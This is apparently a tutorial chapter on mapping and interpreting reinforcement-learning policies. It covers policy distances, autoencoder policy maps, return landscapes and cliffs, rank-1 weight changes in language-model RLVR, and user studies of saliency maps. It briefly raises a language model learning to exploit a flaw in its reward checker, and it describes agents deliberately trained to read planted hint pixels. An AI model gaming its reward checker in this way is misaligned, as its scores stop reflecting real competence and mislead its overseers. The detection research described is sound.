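Suppose we draw two maps of these policies. On a map of action probabilities, the policies with μ = 0.5 and μ = 1 are five times as far apart as those with μ = 0 and μ = 0.1. On a map of values, the first pair is about a sixth as far apart as the second. Both maps are correct, but a reader would group the policies differently on each.

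### Which policies count as the same?

For a larger policy, there are several things a distance could compare.

*Parameters* are the easiest to record but usually the worst choice for comparing policies. Reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the outputs. A layer of 64 units has about 10⁸⁹ orderings, so identical policies can lie far apart in parameter space.

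Comparing *actions on a fixed set of states* avoids this problem, but two different actions may have the same effect, as when an agent in a corner pushes against either wall. Comparing *where the policy leads*, through its next states or its state occupancy, treats those actions as equal. Comparing *values* also treats two equally good routes around an obstacle as the same policy.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Policy Abstraction Theory and Representation Learning Approach*, prove that these form an order from finest to coarsest, because equal parameters give equal actions, equal actions give equal transitions, and equal transitions give equal values. The last step requires rewards that depend only on the state. If two actions lead to the same state but one gives a lower reward, policies can have equal transitions but different values.

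They counted how many distinct policies remain in three small environments:

| Environment | By actions | By transitions | By values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nchain | 19,683 | 81 | 63 |
| Upworld | 19,683 | 8,748 | 161 |
| Random | 243 | 108 | 82 |

A perfect map of Upworld would therefore have 19,683 points if policies were compared by their actions and 161 if they were compared by their values, regardless of the plotting software.

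In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of policies on a grid while gradually replacing the agent's moves with random ones. As the randomness increased, the policies' effects and values became more alike. The distance between their actions stayed the same, so a map based on actions would still show two separate policies even when neither had any control.

### Policies rebuilt from a few numbers

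*From Parameters to Behaviors* builds its maps from actions. It starts with 10,000 to 100,000 networks with random parameters and keeps those whose actions are most unusual. An *autoencoder* then squeezes each network's parameters into a short code and builds a new network from the code. Training requires only that the new network choose similar actions on sampled states:

$$D(\pi,\pi') = \sqrt{\sum_i \big(\pi(s_i)-\pi'(s_i)\big)^2}$$

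Any point on this map, including one between known policies, can be turned into a network and run, which a t-SNE map does not allow.

The table shows the rebuilt policies' returns as a fraction of those in the original collection. These results are for large networks, starting with 50,000 of them, in a version of Mountain Car with a continuous engine force.

| Task | 1 number | 2 numbers | 3 numbers |
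|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the right-hand hilltop | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Keep moving fast | 0.68 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Stay high up | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

In the most extreme case, one number represented 121,801 parameters. More complex movements needed longer codes. For front flips by the simulated cheetah, the fraction was 0.54 with a five-number code and 1.20 with a sixteen-number code, though the confidence interval for the latter was 0.80 to 1.63.

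The study attributes the poor recovery of policies that stayed high up to their rarity in the collection. Little or none of the map was devoted to them. The map's low dimension therefore depends partly on which networks were included, and these were random networks selected for variety, not trained agents. The fractions also compare only returns, so a rebuilt policy could earn the same return as the original while behaving differently.

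### A state visited once in 10,000 steps

Suppose two walking robots have policies that agree everywhere except in one state, a stumble that occurs once in 10,000 steps. One robot recovers and the other falls. Their actions differ in only 0.01% of the states they visit, so a map based on actions places them at nearly the same point. If the comparison uses 1,000 sampled states, the sample has only about a 10% chance of including the stumble.

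State occupancy can distinguish the two robots. If each run lasts 1,000 steps and a fallen robot stays down, the second robot spends nearly 5% of its time on the floor. But if the simulator ends the run when the robot falls, it records no time on the floor, and the two points move back together.

*Unsupervised Behavioral Compression* (Fraschini, Tenedini et al., 2026) identifies this weakness in action-based maps. Under a known bound, similar actions imply similar occupancy, but the bound multiplies the length of a run by the *largest* difference in actions over all states, so a small average difference does not guarantee similar occupancy.

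Their method replaces actions with occupancy in both steps. To choose which policies to keep, it scores each policy i by

$$\rho_i = H(d_i) + \mathrm{KL}(d_i\,\|\,\bar d)$$

where $d_i$ is the policy's state occupancy, $\bar d$ is the average occupancy of the whole collection, and the entropy H measures how widely the policy's visits are spread. A policy scores highly if it visits many states, or states that few others visit. In tests on a simulated arm, this rule kept rare policies with high returns that the action-based rule often threw away.

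The autoencoder then learns to make the rebuilt collection visit the same states as the original one. Fraschini and colleagues compared two-dimensional maps for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with every combination of the old and new steps:

| Policies chosen by | Autoencoder trained on | Resulting map |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Actions | No clear structure, mostly low returns |
| Actions | Occupancy | Smoother, but few good policies |
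| Occupancy | Actions | Good policies, scattered about |
| Occupancy | Occupancy | Good policies grouped together |

These maps were judged by eye. Firmer evidence comes from using longer codes and searching the occupancy-based space for good policies. In Hopper, this search succeeded where the action-based version failed, and for walking backwards it found policies better than any in the original collection. In Mountain Car and the arm tasks, the two versions did about equally well.

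The new objective compares the collections as wholes, so a decoder that rebuilt policy X as Y and Y as X would get a perfect score. Training on small random batches discourages such swaps, but a user should still run the rebuilt policy and compare it with the original before treating a point on the map as that policy.

Occupancy also leaves out the order in which an agent visits states. If the state records the agent's position but not its direction, circling a room clockwise gives the same occupancy as circling it anticlockwise.

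### Arranging policies by their returns

A third way to make a map is to decide in advance what should place policies close together. *Learning Policy Representations for Steerable Behavior Synthesis* collects about 500 policies per robot by training agents with different trade-offs between rewards and saving them at many stages. A network turns 32 state-action pairs from a run into a code of 32 numbers. For each reward, such as speed or energy use, a further step reduces the code to four numbers. Training moves codes together when their policies' returns are similar and apart when the returns differ.

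Returns change smoothly from one side of the resulting maps to the other. When the same data is mapped without the training objective's pulling and pushing, the returns are jumbled. The smoothness therefore comes from the objective and isn't evidence that policies naturally line up by return.

The arrangement is still useful for finding policies. In 100 trials with the simulated cheetah, the method searched the map for a policy with a chosen forward return and a limit on energy use. It succeeded in 98 trials according to its own network's predictions, compared with 11 for the map without the pulling and pushing. When run, the chosen policies missed the target return by 11.67% on average, compared with 40.8% for the other map.

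An unrestricted search drifted into empty parts of the map, where predicted returns no longer matched real ones. The method therefore restricts the search to directions in which nearby training policies vary. Clicking on a blank region between two clusters may likewise not produce a sensible mixture of the two.

### Is the low dimension real?

One way to find out is to ask how few numbers a system can manage with.

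Sridhar Mahadevan's *proto-value functions* (2005) were an early attempt to find a small set of building blocks for value functions. The method links each state to those one step away and represents these links with a matrix L = D − A, where A marks which states are linked and D holds each state's number of links. The proto-value functions are the eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. These eigenvectors change least from one state to the next, and they depend on the layout of the environment but not on the rewards.

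For the three-cell corridor, the patterns are (1, 1, 1), (−1, 0, 1) and (1, −2, 1), with eigenvalues 0, 1 and 3. Adding 0.903 times the first pattern to 0.095 times the second gives (0.808, 0.903, 0.998), very close to the best policy's values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Two numbers are therefore nearly enough to describe three values, and in a large maze a few dozen might be enough to describe thousands. This works when neighbouring states have similar values. Smooth patterns fit badly along the edge of a cliff, where one step separates safety from disaster, and the error is largest where the choice of action matters most.

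Tiwari and colleagues' bound of 2d + 1 dimensions, where d is the number of action dimensions, applies to the states themselves. To estimate the dimension from recorded runs, they compared each state's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the states are spread evenly over an m-dimensional surface, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first with probability 2⁻ᵐ, which is a quarter of the time in two dimensions and about one time in a thousand in ten.

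This method can give misleading results when states are recorded a moment apart, because a single run is a path, which has only one dimension. Tiwari and colleagues reduced this problem by sampling states at random from many runs.

### Squeezing a network through two numbers

Todorov and Sabatelli (2026), in *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces*, tested whether an agent can learn when its network reduces each state to a few numbers. An encoder turns the state into several hundred features z. A fixed random matrix B, whose columns are perpendicular and of length 1, reduces them to k numbers, h = Bᵀz. The policy and value estimates can use only h, so if the agent still learns, k numbers are enough.

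In simple control tasks, agents did as well as usual with k = 2 and badly with k = 1. In MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, a k of 1 to 3 was enough. The threshold varied across five full Atari games and four simulated robot tasks, but it was always small compared with the 512 or 256 features. Widening the encoder for a humanoid robot while keeping k at 8 made little difference. An agent learning ten robot-arm tasks at once did slightly better with k = 24 than with no limit.

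With k = 2, we can plot h directly without losing information, since the rest of the network receives only those two numbers. The points for Acrobot, a swinging two-link arm, formed a thin band along which the estimated value changed smoothly. A single run moved mostly from the low end of the band to the high end. In Freeway, a road-crossing game, runs kept returning to the same parts of the band.

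These results show that a compact solution exists, but not that an ordinary agent, trained without the limit, uses one. The value of k is also a less direct measure of the environment's complexity than it seems. Todorov and Sabatelli prove that k is large enough once it reaches the rank of the map from features to values. But a network with a single value output has a rank of at most 1 in any environment, because the encoder can compute V(s) by itself and pass it on as one number. The policy is the harder test because it has to produce several outputs. The humanoid learned reliably with k = 8 despite having 17 action dimensions, which is more surprising than two numbers being enough for an arm with three actions.

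### Weight changes in language models

Researchers have recently asked the same question about large language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks a model's answers, for instance to mathematics problems, and training reinforces the correct ones. For each weight matrix, let ΔW be the difference between the trained and the original weights. The *singular value decomposition* writes it as a sum of simple patterns:

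$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$$

Keeping only the first term gives a *rank-1* change. For a matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, this replaces 16.8 million numbers with about 8,200.

*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) found that models rebuilt from rank-1 changes closely match the fully trained ones, across training steps and several model families. The changes also grow nearly linearly, which made it possible to estimate their direction from an early part of training and extrapolate. On a mathematics test, the extrapolated versions of three models did at least as well as the trained ones, without further training.

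Even if one direction is enough for a good score, training may have changed other directions too. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) scales the rank-1 change up to the size of the full change before testing it. If the first term held only a quarter of the total squared change, this scaling would double its size. A good score would then show that the direction is useful, even though three quarters of the squared change lay in other directions. The first term's share, σ₁² divided by the sum of all the σᵢ², is therefore worth reporting alongside the score. *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026) tracks a share of this kind through training.

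Rebuilding a finished model also can't show whether the other directions helped during training. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) tests this more directly on a number puzzle. Every 10 steps, it keeps only the rank-1 part of the change so far and continues training from there, then compares the result with ordinary training. If the discarded part is only noise, removing it should not make the result worse.

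Even if changes were rank-1 in every case, a map based on them would show little. The saved versions of one model would lie along a line in order of training time. Their positions would not show which problems the model had learned to solve, or whether it had also learned to exploit a flaw in the checking program.

### Why the axes have no names

Todorov and Sabatelli report that the axes of their two-dimensional maps don't correspond to anything meaningful in the environment, and there is little reason to expect them to.

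Suppose a Seaquest agent had just two internal numbers, 3 for oxygen and 1 for divers, and its output depended only on oxygen, with weights (1, 0). Rotating these numbers by 45 degrees gives 1.41 and 2.83, each a blend of oxygen and divers. If we rotate the weights too, to (0.71, 0.71), the output is still 3. The agent behaves identically, so its reward doesn't favor the version in which each number has a single meaning. An autoencoder's map is even less constrained, because the decoder can undo bending and stretching as well as rotation. The distances on the map are therefore arbitrary, as the axes are, unless something in the training fixes them.

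We can establish what a direction on a policy map means only by testing it. Suppose someone labels the horizontal axis of a map of robot policies "speed". If the map can turn points back into policies, we can pick points the labeller never saw, move each one to the right, run the resulting policies and measure how fast the robots go. We should also measure what else changes. If the robots speed up but also fall more often, "speed" is a wrong or at least incomplete label.

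## Plotting returns around a policy during training

Instead of moving a point on a policy map and running the resulting policy, we can change a policy network's raw parameters directly. If we shift them in two directions and measure the return at each point, we get part of the policy's return surface.

### From a checkpoint to a surface

1. Save the network's parameters θ at some moment in training. This saved copy is a *checkpoint*.
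2. Choose two directions, δ and η. Each is a list with one number per parameter.
3. For each point (α, β) on a grid, build a network with parameters θ + αδ + βη. Run it for many episodes without training it, and average the returns.
4. Plot the average as height or colour over α and β, and make a second plot of its standard error.

*Cliff Diving* (Sullivan, Terry and colleagues, 2022), the main study of this kind, plotted surfaces for 27 environments: 5 classic exercises such as Mountain Car, 10 simulated robot tasks and 12 Atari games. It ran the policy at each grid point for at least 200,000 steps, so a typical plot, with a 31 × 31 grid, took 192 million steps. The plot for the Atari game Solaris took more than 16 billion. The surfaces show undiscounted returns because the discounted policy gradient that algorithms estimate is not the gradient of any surface.

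### Filter normalization

The length of a random direction has to suit the network's weights. For example, a network with two weights might output w₂ · max(0, w₁x) for an input x. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) then give the same output for every input. Adding 0.5 to both weights, however, raises the output for x = 1 from 1 to 2.25 in the first network and to 6.3 in the second, so the second would look much more fragile on a plot.

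Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, solved this problem for image classifiers with *filter normalization*. They draw a random direction d and rescale the part that belongs to filter j of layer i, so that it is as long as the filter's own list of weights:

$$d_{i,j} \leftarrow \frac{d_{i,j}}{\|d_{i,j}\|}\,\|\theta_{i,j}\|$$

In a layer without filters, the weights that feed one unit count as a filter. A step of 0.5 now changes each filter by half its length. In the example, the weights become (1.5, 1.5) and (15, 0.15), and both outputs are 2.25.

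In plots without normalization, Li and colleagues found that a classifier trained on small batches of images looked flatter than one trained on large batches, but adding a penalty on large weights reversed this. The small-batch classifier made fewer test errors with or without the penalty. In normalized plots, flatter surfaces did go with fewer errors. However, *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes* (2024) reports that normalization controls the size of the weight changes but not of the resulting changes in each layer's output, which still exploded in some networks.

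### Directions that training follows

Random directions show little about the path of training, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. In n dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about √(2/(πn)), or 0.0008 for a million parameters.

One alternative is the policy gradient, the direction in which the return should rise fastest. Another is to apply PCA to a series of checkpoints and use the first two components as axes. Li and colleagues found that two components accounted for between 40% and 90% of the variation in their classifiers' training paths. This plane shows the path well, but the path also determines which part of the surface we see.

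### Broad peaks and noisy spikes

Sullivan and colleagues first plotted returns along filter-normalized random directions around each agent's best checkpoint. The surfaces for classic control tasks had broad peaks that often filled the plot. Those for Atari games with rare rewards were mostly flat or covered in spikes. The surface for Pitfall!, for instance, was flat with several deep holes. A flat region helps explain why an agent stops learning, since small changes to its parameters don't affect its return.

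Repeating the plots for 18 newly trained agents in each of four environments gave surfaces that looked very similar within each environment, so the general shape doesn't depend on one lucky training run.

Individual spikes are less reliable. The average standard error was 0.8% of the mean return in Acrobot, 22% in Breakout and 65% in Montezuma's Revenge. According to the study's text, games with rare rewards got 1 or 2 million steps per point, but its list of settings gives only 200,000 for Montezuma's Revenge and Venture, which had the largest relative errors. Sullivan and colleagues interpret higher points near the Montezuma's Revenge agent as better policies that training missed. With errors this large, the highest of the 961 points is probably due partly to luck, and rerunning that policy on new episodes would show how much.

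### Why the cliffs appeared along the gradient

Plots along the random directions showed little sign of *cliffs*, where the return holds steady or rises for a short distance and then collapses. Sullivan and colleagues found them by replacing one random direction with the policy gradient, estimated from a million steps. In Hopper and in a task with a double pendulum on a cart, the return fell sharply a short way along the gradient but changed much more gently in the random direction.

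Some difference is expected, because small effects add up along the gradient and mostly cancel in a random direction. Suppose a network has a million parameters and the return has a slope of 0.001 with respect to each. A step of length 1 along the gradient changes the return by about 0.001 × √1,000,000 = 1. A random step of the same length typically changes it by about 0.0008. This calculation applies only to small steps, but it shows how a random plane can miss a direction in which the return changes quickly.

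The axes also have different units. A filter-normalized direction has the same length as the policy's full parameter vector, while Sullivan and colleagues scaled the gradient to length 1. They acknowledge that this difference could create false cliffs. The double pendulum provides better evidence because its return fell much faster along the gradient than in the opposite direction, and both directions use the same units.

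They then plotted the return along the gradient at evenly spaced checkpoints throughout training, and found occasional cliffs in almost every environment. In the next experiment, they counted a drop as a cliff only if the return fell by at least half within a distance of 0.04. The drop also had to span at least a quarter of the range of returns in that environment's plot, to exclude small drops caused by noise.

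### A2C and PPO at the edge

A cliff on a plot matters for training only if an update can carry the policy over it. Sullivan and colleagues tested whether this happens using 12 cliff checkpoints and 12 others. They trained from each checkpoint for 2,048 steps with A2C, which follows an estimate of the policy gradient, or with PPO, which also limits how far an update can usefully change the action probabilities. They measured the return over 1,000 episodes before and after training, and repeated this ten times. The table shows the average percentage change in return for each learning rate and number of steps collected per update in each parallel copy of the environment.

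| Steps per update | Learning rate | A2C, cliff | A2C, other | PPO, cliff | PPO, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.000001 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 128 | 0.0001 | −4 | 2.3 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| 128 | 0.01 | −0.3 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 128 | 0.5 | −8.5 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2,048 | 0.000001 | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| 2,048 | 0.0001 | −7.0 | 4.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| 2,048 | 0.01 | −3.9 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
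| 2,048 | 0.5 | −3.6 | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

A2C lost return at the cliffs in all eight settings and gained return elsewhere in seven. This is good evidence that the cliffs are more than an artefact of plotting. It doesn't show how often they disrupt normal training, because Sullivan and colleagues used some poorly tuned settings to make the agent step far enough.

The evidence about PPO is weaker. Its return fell slightly at the cliffs in three settings, although Sullivan and colleagues mention only one small decrease in the text. PPO's return never changed by more than 0.4%, even at the ordinary checkpoints where A2C gained up to 4.4%. PPO may have avoided the cliffs only because it hardly changed the policy in these short trials. Recording how far each algorithm moved the action probabilities would help to show whether PPO took smaller steps or moved in better directions. Sullivan and colleagues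 leave open which part of PPO is responsible.

### Features that come from the plot

Axis scale affects whether a drop in return looks like a cliff, because any continuous drop looks gentle if we zoom in far enough and sudden if we zoom out. A caption should therefore give the distance in a meaningful unit, such as the length of one training update.

*Noise in the return* can make a smooth surface look jagged. Ilyas and colleagues plotted the same surface for a simulated humanoid with different numbers of runs per point. With as few runs as training normally uses, good and bad policies were impossible to tell apart, but with many runs the surface was fairly smooth. Quadrupling the number of runs only halves the standard error, so precise plots require many runs.

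*Missing directions* are harder to handle, because a plane covers only two of perhaps a million dimensions. Li and colleagues show that the curvature in a random plane is a weighted average of the curvatures in the full space. Suppose a return surface curves downwards with strength 1 in 999 directions and upwards with strength 100 in one. The average is (−999 + 100)/1,000, or about −0.9, so a typical random plane shows a peak even though the return rises in one direction. Noise aside, an upward curve on a plot proves that the full surface curves upwards in at least one direction, but a plot without one is only weak evidence that no such direction exists.

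Repeating the plot with new random directions is the obvious check. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, go further and replace the plane with many random directions, each tested forwards and backwards. If Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ are the changes in return after a step of length α in the direction d and in its opposite, then near the checkpoint

$$\Delta^+ - \Delta^- \approx 2\alpha\,\nabla R\cdot d, \qquad \Delta^+ + \Delta^- \approx \alpha^2\, d^\top H d$$

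where ∇R is the gradient of the return and H is its table of second derivatives. If the return is 100 at the checkpoint, 103 after the forward step and 95 after the backward one, the difference is 8 and the sum is −2. The surface slopes upwards along d and curves downwards.

Ahmed and colleagues used this method on a small grid with a better and a worse goal, where they could calculate the gradient exactly. About a quarter of the training runs still ended at the worse goal, so noisy gradients were not the cause. Around one such solution, the surface was nearly flat and no sampled direction improved the return. The return dropped along the straight line from this solution to a better one, though Ahmed and colleagues warn that a curved path may avoid such a drop. They also note that in networks much larger than theirs, random sampling is likely to miss the directions training would take.

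### Taking real training steps

Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) avoid that problem in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* by using the training algorithm to choose the directions. They took 600 checkpoints from three algorithms, including PPO. From each checkpoint, they made 1,000 separate single updates, each with a different batch of experience, and ran every resulting policy for 1,000 steps.

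Policies with similar average returns after an update differed widely in how much those returns varied. For some policies, up to about one in ten updates cut the return to less than half its most common value. In Hopper, one policy with widely varying returns had a fast, curved gait that often failed, while another with a similar average return hopped upright and steadily. A graph of average return over training would not have shown this difference.

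The simulator, the policies and the starting state had no randomness, so these drops can't be sampling noise. They are consistent with the smooth surface that Ilyas and colleagues found, because averaging over random actions and many starts can smooth out a drop that affects only some of the runs.

Rahn and colleagues also compared successful and failing runs from the same neighbourhood. The two usually earned reward at the same rate until the failing robot suddenly stumbled or got stuck. The return surface couldn't have shown this, because it has no axis for the state. Researchers can use the surface to explain why performance fluctuates during training or to identify a policy that is sensitive to small changes, but they would need experiments on the robot's input or its network to explain why it moved its leg forward at a particular moment.

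There were also safer policies nearby. The return almost never collapsed along straight lines between checkpoints from the same run, even checkpoints more than 100,000 updates apart, but it often dropped sharply along lines between different runs. Rahn and colleagues then sampled the updates that could follow each proposed update, and rejected the proposal if the worst of the resulting returns had become too low. After only 40 gradient steps, this made the policies less prone to sudden failure than ordinary training did.

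### From a picture to a width

In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) reduce the surface to one number. They shift each layer's weights in a random direction by a fraction ε of the length of that layer's weight vector, and record the ε at which half of the changed policies no longer solve the task. This *neighbourhood width* lets them compare many agents without judging pictures by eye.

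Evolution strategies had the widest neighbourhoods. This method tries random changes to a network's weights and moves towards the ones that score well, so its result is partly explained by training on nearly the same kind of disturbance that the width measures. When the task kept changing, methods tended to combine learning new tasks with remembering old ones better if a larger share of their policies' neighbours solved both the current task and the next.

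*Flat-RLVR* (2026) applies the search for flat regions to language model training. It cites earlier evidence that flatter reward surfaces make policies more robust to disturbances in actions, states and rewards.

### When the height is a loss

Flatness has a different meaning when a plot shows training loss instead of return. The actor's loss usually depends on a critic, and a plot of that loss with the critic frozen can differ from the return surface even if the critic is accurate.

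When the corridor agent tosses a fair coin at every step, p, its probability of moving right, is 0.5. From the middle cell, the value of moving right is then 0.60 and the value of moving left is 0.15. If a critic has learned these values exactly and we freeze it, the predicted return is 0.15 + 0.45p. This gives the correct 0.38 at p = 0.5. At p = 1 it gives 0.60, although the true return is 0.9, because the critic's values are still based on coin tosses after the first move. An inaccurate critic can even put the peak at the wrong end. If its values were 0.95 for left and 0.9 for right, the predicted return would be highest at p = 0, where the true return is 0.

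Ilyas and colleagues compared the true return with the *surrogate objective*, the quantity that PPO and TRPO maximize at each update. The two surfaces agreed fairly well early in training, but later the steps that raised the objective often lowered the return. For PPO, this mismatch persisted even with far more data per update than usual. In *Moments Matter* (2026), Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer made 10,000 single updates in each of four robot tasks and compared the critic's values with the returns that followed. The correlation was 0.74 for HalfCheetah but only 0.20 for Walker2D.

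A critic's own loss surface needs frozen data as well, since its training targets change as the agent learns. Liu, Guo and Gill (2026), in *Visualizing Critic Match Loss Landscapes for Interpretation of Online Reinforcement Learning*, fix a set of states, actions and targets $y_t$ and plot

$$L(\alpha,\beta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \big(\hat J(x_t,u_t;\,w + \alpha\delta + \beta\eta) - y_t\big)^2$$

where $\hat J$ is the critic's estimate of future cost for state $x_t$ and action $u_t$, w is its list of parameters, and δ and η are the principal components of its training path. They acknowledge that this surface doesn't reproduce the loss the critic faced during training.

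Their results show that a flat loss surface doesn't guarantee a good controller. A controller that balanced a pole had a sharpness of 7.95 and a low-loss area of 3.5, while one that failed to steady a spacecraft had a sharpness of 0.27 and an area of 20.6. Liu and colleagues attribute the large area to several shallow patches that joined up. The comparison covers one selected run from each of two different systems, so it can't establish that sharp critics are better either.

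*A Loss Landscape Visualization Framework for Interpreting Reinforcement Learning* combines the critic's surface with plots of the actor's loss under a frozen critic, the actor's path against time and TD error, and TD error against the state. It applies them to four versions of a spacecraft controller, all of which failed. Two versions used methods that limit the effect of extreme errors. Their TD errors fell during training, so training would have seemed to be going well from TD error alone, but their thrusters still ended up close to maximum torque and the craft never settled.

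The framework attributes the controller's push towards its torque limits to the shape of the actor's surface, a wedge that is steep in one direction and nearly flat in the other. The plots fit this explanation but don't test it. With no successful controller for comparison, we can't tell whether a good one would also have a wedge. The axes come from the actor's path, and in the basic version 97.2% of its variation lay along a single direction, so the plane partly reflects the drift it is meant to explain. The study suggests penalizing torques near the limit. One way to test the explanation would be to train with that penalty and check whether the controller settles and the wedge disappears.

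## Testing whether people understand the agent better

An engineer can learn nothing from a picture of an agent even if the picture is accurate. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to compare how well people do a task with the picture and how well other people do the same task without it.

### What to measure

The most direct test is to ask people to predict the agent's next action. Their scores depend heavily on the situations chosen. If the agent usually does what a person would do, people who know nothing about it will predict well, so situations where it does something surprising are more informative.

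Researchers can ask people to choose the better agent for a job, much as a buyer would, or to find a fault in an agent, much as a developer would. A fault-finding test needs to include some sound agents, because otherwise someone who calls every agent faulty will get full marks. Some studies also ask people to describe the agent's strategy or say what it values.

*Trusting an agent the right amount* means following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Suppose an agent is right in 80 situations out of 100. Someone who always follows it makes 80 correct decisions. Someone who follows it in 76 of those 80 and correctly overrules it in 16 of the other 20 makes 92. The second person's trust is better judged, though the first would probably report trusting the agent more.

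Ratings of satisfaction or confidence are quicker to collect than test results, but people who misunderstand the agent can be just as satisfied and confident as people who understand it.

### Thirty-one students and a planted hint

Greydanus and colleagues deliberately built agents that earned high scores for the wrong reason. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame. The brightness of these pixels encoded the action an expert agent would most likely take. They then trained agents to copy the expert from these frames. Control agents had the same training but with random hint pixels, so they had to learn from the game itself.

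After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at least as well as the human baseline, and Greydanus and colleagues could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play. Saliency maps made with their blur method showed a clear difference in all three games they tried.

They then surveyed 31 students, who watched one agent of each kind play Breakout, first in plain video and then with saliency maps. Each time, the students said which agent had the more robust strategy. These are the numbers of students behind the published percentages:

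| Answer | Video only | Video with saliency |
|---|---|---|
| Sound agent | 11 | 18 |
| Hint-reading agent | 15 | 8 |
| Can't tell | 5 | 5 |

Saliency raised the number of correct answers by seven, but 13 students still did not pick the sound agent, and 8 of them picked the flawed one. The sample is also small. For a share $\hat p$ among n people, a standard 95% interval (Wilson's) is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

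The 95% confidence interval for 18 of 31 students is about 41% to 74%, so we can't be sure that most students like these would answer correctly. For 11 of 31, the interval is 21% to 53%.

The overlap between the two intervals doesn't settle whether saliency helped, because the same students answered both times. We would need to know how many changed their minds in each direction, which the published table does not show. If 7 students switched to the sound agent and none switched away, the probability of a split at least that lopsided occurring by chance would be 1.6%. If 10 switched to it and 3 switched away, the probability would be about 9%.

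Everyone saw the plain video first, so some of the change may come from seeing the same clips a second time, or from students guessing that the new picture was supposed to change their minds. A control group that watched the plain video twice would have shown how much of the change came from the second viewing.

The students also said what information each agent mainly used. For the hint-reading agent, 21 named the ball after watching plain video, and 21 named the hint pixels after seeing saliency maps. For the sound agent, the number who named the ball fell from 13 to 10 with the maps, probably because they showed the agent also responding to the paddle and bricks.

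The planted fault was unusually easy to show on a saliency map because it had its own patch of the screen. If an agent instead misjudges the ball's speed, the map may be bright on the ball both for that agent and for a good one.

### Predicting the next move

In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) asked 40 people to predict a Pac-Man agent's next turn in ten clips. After each clip, half saw three screenshots and the other half saw object saliency maps of the same frames. The saliency group was right 58.0% of the time and the screenshot group 56.5%, which was not a significant difference.

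Results varied between clips. In one, 75% of the screenshot group expected Pac-Man to turn left for a cherry, while 60% of the saliency group correctly predicted that it would continue down towards some pellets. The saliency group did better on two clips and worse on one. None of these three differences is significant after a standard correction for testing ten clips, but a test across all ten clips suggested that the effect of saliency depended on the clip.

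The maps in this study replaced the screenshots, so the people who saw them couldn't see the maze walls or tell what each object was. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) instead added explanations to the game screen. Their 124 participants, none of whom had taken an AI course, watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four areas at each of 14 decision points.

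One group saw only the game. The others also saw saliency maps, *reward bars* or both. Reward bars come from *reward decomposition*, which trains the agent to keep a separate Q-value for each type of reward c:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

If attacking a fort scores +9 for damage to enemies and −2 for damage to friends, its total is 7. If attacking a tank scores +5 and 0, its total is 5. The bars show that the fort scores higher because of the damage to enemies.

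People predicted each move before they saw its explanation, so an explanation could help only with later moves. No group improved steadily over the 14 decisions. When the agent's choice was counter-intuitive, no group did better than random guessing. On four easy decisions, at least 75% of the people without explanations were right.

On three other decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best. Some people with both tried to weigh everything they had seen, while people without explanations could use simpler reasoning, such as expecting the agent to attack the enemy with the lowest health. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

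### Working out what an agent values

The same participants were better at describing how the agent made decisions if they had seen explanations. Those who saw both saliency maps and reward bars scored significantly higher than the control group, which saw neither (p = 0.005). Neither explanation alone significantly improved scores over the control group. Pooling the groups gave clearer evidence of a benefit from reward bars (p = 0.012) than from saliency maps (p = 0.086).

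*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) tested reward bars together with HIGHLIGHTS, which picks moments where the choice of action matters most. People saw moments chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS or at random, with or without reward bars. They judged which of two rewards an agent favored, or whether it favored neither. The analysis included 127 people for a driving task and 159 for Pac-Man.

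Reward bars improved people's answers in both the driving task and Pac-Man. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pac-Man, and combining it with reward bars was no better overall than showing reward bars with random moments. Septon and colleagues suggest that the combination helped when an agent's preferences were close in strength. For one driving agent, people shown the combination were right 55% of the time, compared with 44% for reward bars with random moments, but the margins of error overlap widely. For an agent that slightly preferred blue ghosts to ordinary pills, the best group was right 31% of the time, about the same as guessing among three answers.

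Reward bars probably do help, but this test favoured them because it asked about the quantities they display. People with reward bars also saw still images, while the others saw videos, so we can't separate the effect of the bars from that of the format. Reward bars also require training the agent with separate rewards from the start, so they can't explain an agent already trained in the usual way.

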